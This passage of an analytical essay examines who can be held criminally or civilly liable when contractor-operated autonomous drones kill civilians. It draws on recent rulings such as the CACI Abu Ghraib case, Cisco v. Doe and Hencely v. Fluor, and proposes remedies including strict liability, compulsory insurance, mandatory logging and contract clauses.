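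An appeals court upheld the award in March 2026 by two votes to one. In June, however, the Supreme Court ruled in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026) that under the 1789 law, courts may not create new rights to sue over violations of international norms. It left open only claims that correspond to three eighteenth-century offences, including piracy. The men suing CACI argued that torture for profit, committed without a government's authority in a place no foreign sovereign controlled, was close enough to piracy. The appeals court disagreed and reversed itself on 28 August, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026) reports. The reversal concerned the men's right to sue, not the jury's findings about CACI's conduct. The men petitioned the Supreme Court on 30 November, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Iraqis Tortured at Abu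 Ghraib Ask Supreme Court to Restore Historic Verdict* (2026).

Jurisdiction was unusually favourable in this case until *Cisco*. In the March ruling, the court reasoned that the United States had governed Iraq in 2003 and controlled the prison as completely as it controls Guantánamo Bay. Few private forces work in places their home state governs.

The plaintiffs also had Army investigators' detailed reports on the abuse, which the judge let the jury see. One report recommended that a CACI interrogator lose his job and security clearance, partly for misleading the investigators, according to ASIS International's *Legal Report April 2026* (2026). The Fourth Circuit (2026) noted in its March opinion that reports of abuse had reached the company's Virginia headquarters in October 2003. Survivors could testify about what people had done to them. CACI was still in business two decades later, with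 enough money to pay $42 million, whereas Executive Outcomes closed within two years of leaving Sierra Leone.

Families of the civilians killed in Haiti lack most of these advantages, starting with the names of the people who flew the drones.

### The act, the intent and the people behind them

The Nisour Square convictions were for ordinary crimes under American law. No private contractor had yet faced trial for war crimes or crimes against humanity, according to a 2024 Lieber Institute essay on modern mercenaries. Software would make every step of such a trial harder.

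Suppose again that an autonomous drone mistakes a bus for an army truck. This time, a government has hired a company to fly the drone instead of arming a militia, and four firms share the work.

| Firm | What its staff decided | Evidence that could make one of them a suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which vehicles the model can recognise | Messages in which an engineer agrees to make buses a target |
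| Trainer | Which footage to use and how to label it | Proof that someone knowingly labelled buses as army trucks |
| Integrator | How certain the software must be before it attacks | A test report on misidentified buses that a manager read and ignored |
| Operator | When and where to launch | A warning that buses used the road at that hour |

A prosecutor must first identify an act. In the Nisour Square case, jurors could ask who fired at which car. Here, the crew launched the drone before the bus came into view, and the engineers had finished their work months earlier. That makes this step difficult but not impossible, since launching a weapon is still an act.

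Intent is the larger obstacle, because war crimes usually require that the accused acted wilfully, which can include recklessness. *Drones, Automated Weapons, and Private Military Contractors* (Dickinson, 2018) summarises the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's view that a deliberate order or a deliberately malicious program would be an easy case. If nobody meant to hit civilians or was reckless about it, Crootof concludes that nobody is directly liable under criminal law, and she prefers to make someone pay damages.

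Whether a risk counts as reckless may depend on a person's role in the organisation. If each flight has a 3 percent chance of hitting a civilian vehicle, a technician who launches one drone can say that a mistake was unlikely, but a manager who approves 100 flights faces a 95 percent chance of at least one mistake (1 − 0.97^100). Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, people intend a consequence if they know it will occur in the ordinary course of events, so the manager is easier to accuse than the technician. But the manager could reply that every flight was meant to hit a truck, and courts have not settled whether knowing a weapon's error rate is enough to prove intent.

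A supplier can be guilty of aiding a crime without committing it. In 1946 a British military court sentenced Bruno Tesch, whose firm supplied Zyklon B gas to Auschwitz, and his deputy to death because they knew what the gas was for. It acquitted the firm's gassing technician, who had no influence over the sales. A court could draw the same distinction between a software company's executives and its programmers. International tribunals have disagreed about whether a helper must want to assist the crime or need only know of it. The International Criminal Court's statute requires the helper to want to assist, which would protect a firm that knew about its customer's crimes but sold to it only for the money.

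Aiding a crime also requires that somebody committed it. If the people on the bus died only because of a software error that nobody intended or recklessly risked, there was no crime for the developer to aid.

Superiors can be responsible for crimes they did not order. The Yugoslavia tribunal required prosecutors to prove that the superior had effective control over the offenders, knew or had reason to know about the crime, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it. A person without formal rank can qualify as a superior. At Abu Ghraib, some soldiers who abused detainees regarded the contractors as the "competent authority", and the Lieber Institute essay argues that those contractors may have had effective control over them. That argument seems weak, because taking advice from a contractor is different from being subject to the contractor's discipline.

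A drone has no intent, so it cannot be a guilty subordinate. Gerald Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), says that command responsibility fails when applied to autonomous weapons, but later argues that a commander who deploys one with serious, foreseeable defects could be liable under that doctrine. The second argument works better if prosecutors accuse the commander of using a weapon recklessly, as they might accuse someone who shelled a town with a gun known to be inaccurate. That charge does not require them to treat the drone as a subordinate.

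### Who decides in a swarm

Several drones can share a decision, and engineers choose how before the flight. Burak Oktenli, writing for the Lieber Institute in July 2026, describes three ways to share one.

In one arrangement, a small group of drones attacks only when every drone's own condition for attacking is met. Oktenli considers responsibility fairly easy to trace here because people confirm each drone's attack and the confirmations leave a record. Each person who confirmed made an identifiable choice. This depends on people doing the confirming, though, and Oktenli's example is Ukrainian drone teams early in the war, which were hardly swarms. If software checked the conditions instead, the choice would belong to whoever set them.

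In a larger, distributed attack, planners expect to lose many drones, and the attack succeeds if enough get through. An investigator cannot tell from one drone's behaviour whether the whole operation was lawful. The investigator could still identify the person who approved the plan, including the number of drones, the area and the acceptable losses, but might not find anyone who chose the particular bus.

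In the last arrangement, the other drones follow one lead drone. The person who set the lead drone's instructions is easy to identify in principle, but it is harder to establish what that person understood about the followers. An enemy can also mislead the whole group by deceiving the lead drone.

These design choices also affect how often a swarm makes mistakes. If each of three drones misidentified a bus 10 percent of the time and their errors were independent, requiring all three to agree would reduce the rate to 0.1 percent, while having them follow a leader would leave it at 10 percent. Drones with the same software tend to make the same mistakes, so the real improvement would be much smaller. A court could still examine a company's decision to choose the riskier arrangement to save time. Oktenli wants lawyers to review that decision before the swarm flies.

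### Contracting and autonomy together

Dickinson argued early on that contracting and autonomy cause more trouble together than separately. A 24-hour patrol by a large armed US drone could require up to 350 people, many of them contractors who maintained the aircraft or analysed its video. The US Air Force said contractors did not choose targets, but Dickinson cites a 2013 newspaper report of a contractor who watched live footage and in effect directed a Navy SEAL to a target.

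When many people each do a small part of the work, none of them may know enough to be guilty. Dickinson draws on the philosopher David Luban's account of Nazi officials who avoided learning what their offices did. Courts can punish that kind of deliberate ignorance, but a contractor who repairs cameras may honestly not know how the client uses them. Prosecutors at Nuremberg tried to get around the problem by asking the judges to declare six whole organisations criminal. The judges agreed for only three, and still required evidence about each member.

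The two problems are worse in combination because each removes the fallback for the other. When a contractor shoots someone outside any military chain of command, a court can still try the shooter, as happened after Nisour Square. When an army's autonomous weapon kills someone without a shooter, investigators can still follow the chain of command to the officer who approved it. A contractor's autonomous weapon may leave them with neither a shooter to try nor a military chain of command to follow. Štandekar (2026), in *PMSCs meet AI-driven swarm drones*, extends the subject to swarms and calls the accountability issues "paradigm-shifting".

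That phrase is too strong for civil cases, where contracting can help victims. In the Abu Ghraib suit, the United States was immune but CACI was not, because it never argued that the government had authorised the specific abuse. A single company that built and operated its own drones would also be easier to sue than an army with many suppliers. The compounding argument is more convincing for criminal trials, which need a guilty individual. Dickinson thought fully autonomous weapons might be decades away, so the attack in Zaporizhzhia makes the argument more urgent.

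### What the records could prove

A machine might be easier to investigate than a soldier because its records could describe a split-second decision more exactly than any soldier could. Guards in Nisour Square remembered incoming fire that Iraqi witnesses did not, and some of the guards' own statements nearly caused the prosecution to fail. According to Oktenli, a good system record could show when a drone's sensors gave conflicting readings, what probability the software assigned to its identification, what that estimate was based on, and whether it changed before the attack.

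The record would have to exist, however, and several companies would hold parts of it.

| Record | Likely holder | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and test results | Developer, trainer | Whether they knew that the model confused buses with trucks |
| Settings for an attack, with the name of whoever approved them | Integrator | Who chose the level of risk |
| Launch order and search area | Operator, client | Who sent the drone, and where |
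| Camera images and the software's estimates | The drone, or a ground station if the radio link held | What the software detected |
| Video from another drone | Operator | Whether the target really was a bus |
| Complaints about earlier strikes | Managers, client | Whether anyone ignored a warning |

A drone's explosion may destroy the data on board, although investigators in Zaporizhzhia reportedly recovered readable data. A drone that works without a radio link sends nothing back before it hits. The launch order and software settings are therefore the most important records to keep, since the operator can store them safely before the flight.

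Even a complete log can be misleading. Oktenli warns that an enemy could feed false information to a swarm for weeks, leaving records that are consistent but wrong about what was on the road. A dishonest company could also alter its logs, unless it had to send a copy to someone else at the time. A flight log is also weak evidence of intent, so prosecutors would still need emails, test reports and witnesses.

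On balance, records are better evidence of what happened than of who is to blame. They weaken the argument that autonomous attacks are impossible to reconstruct, but only when a company keeps proper logs and somebody can force it to hand them over. In the two Iraq cases, American investigators had gained access to the scene and the staff, but a family in a country whose government hired the company may have no investigators to do this for them.

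### Suing the suppliers

A family that cannot identify the drone's operator might sue the firm that supplied the software. Opinio Juris' *Outsourcing Military AI to Private Tech Companies* (2026) compares such firms with private military companies and weapons makers, and with social media companies, whose rules govern what people can say. A July 2026 Small Wars Journal article explains that they fit none of these categories neatly because an AI firm can shape what military users see and prioritise without formally deciding anything.

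*Cisco* has made these suits much harder in the United States. The plaintiffs alleged that Cisco's technology helped the Chinese government find and arrest them because of their religion. The justices ruled out liability for aiding and abetting under the 1789 law. They also held that the Torture Victim Protection Act, which allows suits against someone who "subjects" a person to torture, does not cover people who only assist. According to Tech Policy Press' *Supreme Court Decimates Key Remedies for Tech Complicity in Human Rights Abuse*, Congress is unlikely to fill the gap.

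Ordinary state negligence law may now be more useful. In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), decided two months before *Cisco*, a soldier wounded in a suicide bombing at an American base in Afghanistan sued Fluor under South Carolina law. The bomber worked for a Fluor subcontractor, and an Army investigation blamed the attack mainly on Fluor's poor supervision. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that federal law did not block the suit, because the government had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct he sued over.

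A 1988 case, *Boyle*, gave suppliers of equipment to the US government a separate defence. It protects them if the government approved precise specifications, the product met them and the supplier warned of the product's dangers. AI software may often fail this test. A contract might require a model to recognise 95 percent of trucks but set no target for buses. *Hencely* repeats an example from *Boyle* about an air conditioner: if the government specifies only the cooling capacity, the manufacturer can satisfy both the contract and a state's safety rules. Likewise, a developer could have met its target for trucks and also taken reasonable care over buses. The defence also generally does not cover stock products, which could include a recognition model sold to many customers.

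These rulings would help a foreign family less than they would help an American soldier. The family would have to persuade an American court to apply American law to a death abroad. If a US officer had approved the strike, the contractor could argue that the family was challenging a military decision, and *Hencely* does not rule out that defence.

WhatsApp's suit against the Israeli spyware maker NSO Group went better for the plaintiff. NSO claimed immunity because its customers were governments, but the American courts rejected that claim. In 2025 a jury awarded $167 million in punitive damages, which the judge later cut to about $4 million. But WhatsApp belonged to one of the world's richest companies, and it had evidence because NSO's attacks had passed through WhatsApp's servers. Victims of a drone strike would lack that kind of money and evidence.

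### Secrecy, immunity and empty companies

*Access to justice, accountability and remedies for victims of mercenaries* (2022), a report by the UN Working Group on the use of mercenaries, lists secrecy, complicated corporate structures and uncertain jurisdiction among the main obstacles for victims. The Working Group found too little public information about the victims to give a complete picture of them.

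AI gives governments and companies more to keep secret, since a government can classify a weapon's design and training data, and a company can call its model a trade secret. Courts can sometimes try a case without disclosing secrets. CACI complained that state secrets had made its trial unfair, but the appeals court noted in March that the trial had revealed none and that the company had still been able to contest the main facts. A case that depended on why a classified model mistook a bus for a truck would be much harder to try this way.

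Victims who win in court may still collect nothing. A corporate group can put the contract in a small subsidiary that rents its drones and licenses its software, leaving it with almost nothing to pay a judgment. AI makes such a subsidiary easier to run because fewer employees and less property are needed. Victims would then have to prove that the parent company was also responsible.

### Four remedies

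Strict liability would make the operator pay for civilian harm without proof of intent or carelessness. A family would have to show only that the company's drone caused the death. States already accept such a rule for satellites that fall to earth. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid C$3 million. Because the laws of war permit some attacks that kill civilians, a company might have to pay for a lawful strike. That is defensible when the company profits from the work and the family gained nothing from it. Strict liability would not help anyone who could not identify the drone, nor would it punish a deliberate killing.

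Compulsory insurance could compensate victims when a contractor has no assets to pay them. US law already requires many contractors to insure their own employees overseas, but not the people those employees injure. As an invented example, suppose a company makes 1,200 strikes a year, 3 percent of them kill or injure a civilian, and each case costs $200,000. The insurer would need to charge at least $7.2 million a year, or $6,000 a strike, which is several times the price of a guided FPV drone. Reducing the rate to 1 percent would save $4,000 a strike, giving the company a financial reason to test its software properly. Commercial insurers often refuse to cover war, so a government might have to guarantee the policies. Insurers would also want to see the company's logs, and might check them more persistently than a ministry would.

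Mandatory logging is cheaper and would support the other remedies, though it would not compensate victims by itself. Mako wants autonomous weapons to keep records that let courts judge whether harm was foreseeable, and wants responsibility divided among programmers, manufacturers and commanders, somewhat as in product liability law. The Geneva Academy's *New Working Paper Identifies Regulatory Gaps in UN Draft Instrument* recommends compulsory record-keeping for private companies' weapons-related work. An independent body would need to hold copies, because a company facing a lawsuit has an incentive to destroy its records.

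Contract clauses need no new treaty, and Dickinson has long favoured them. A government could require logs, insurance, access for investigators and the company's consent to be sued in a particular court. *Hencely* makes precise clauses more valuable. Fluor's contract and the base rules required it to supervise its workers, which helped the soldier argue that the company had departed from its instructions. A clause requiring a person to check every target would help the family on the bus make the same argument. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) predicts that defence contractors will reconsider their prices because of the ruling, so governments would probably pay for some of this protection. But the client writes the contract, and a patron that wants deniability will leave these clauses out.

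Strict liability backed by insurance would help victims' families most, provided that logs identify the operator. For strikes that nobody can trace, governments could set up compensation funds like those many countries maintain for victims of hit-and-run drivers, financed by a levy on licensed companies for each armed drone. Careful companies would object to paying for the crimes of secretive ones, but they would also have a reason to help identify the companies responsible.
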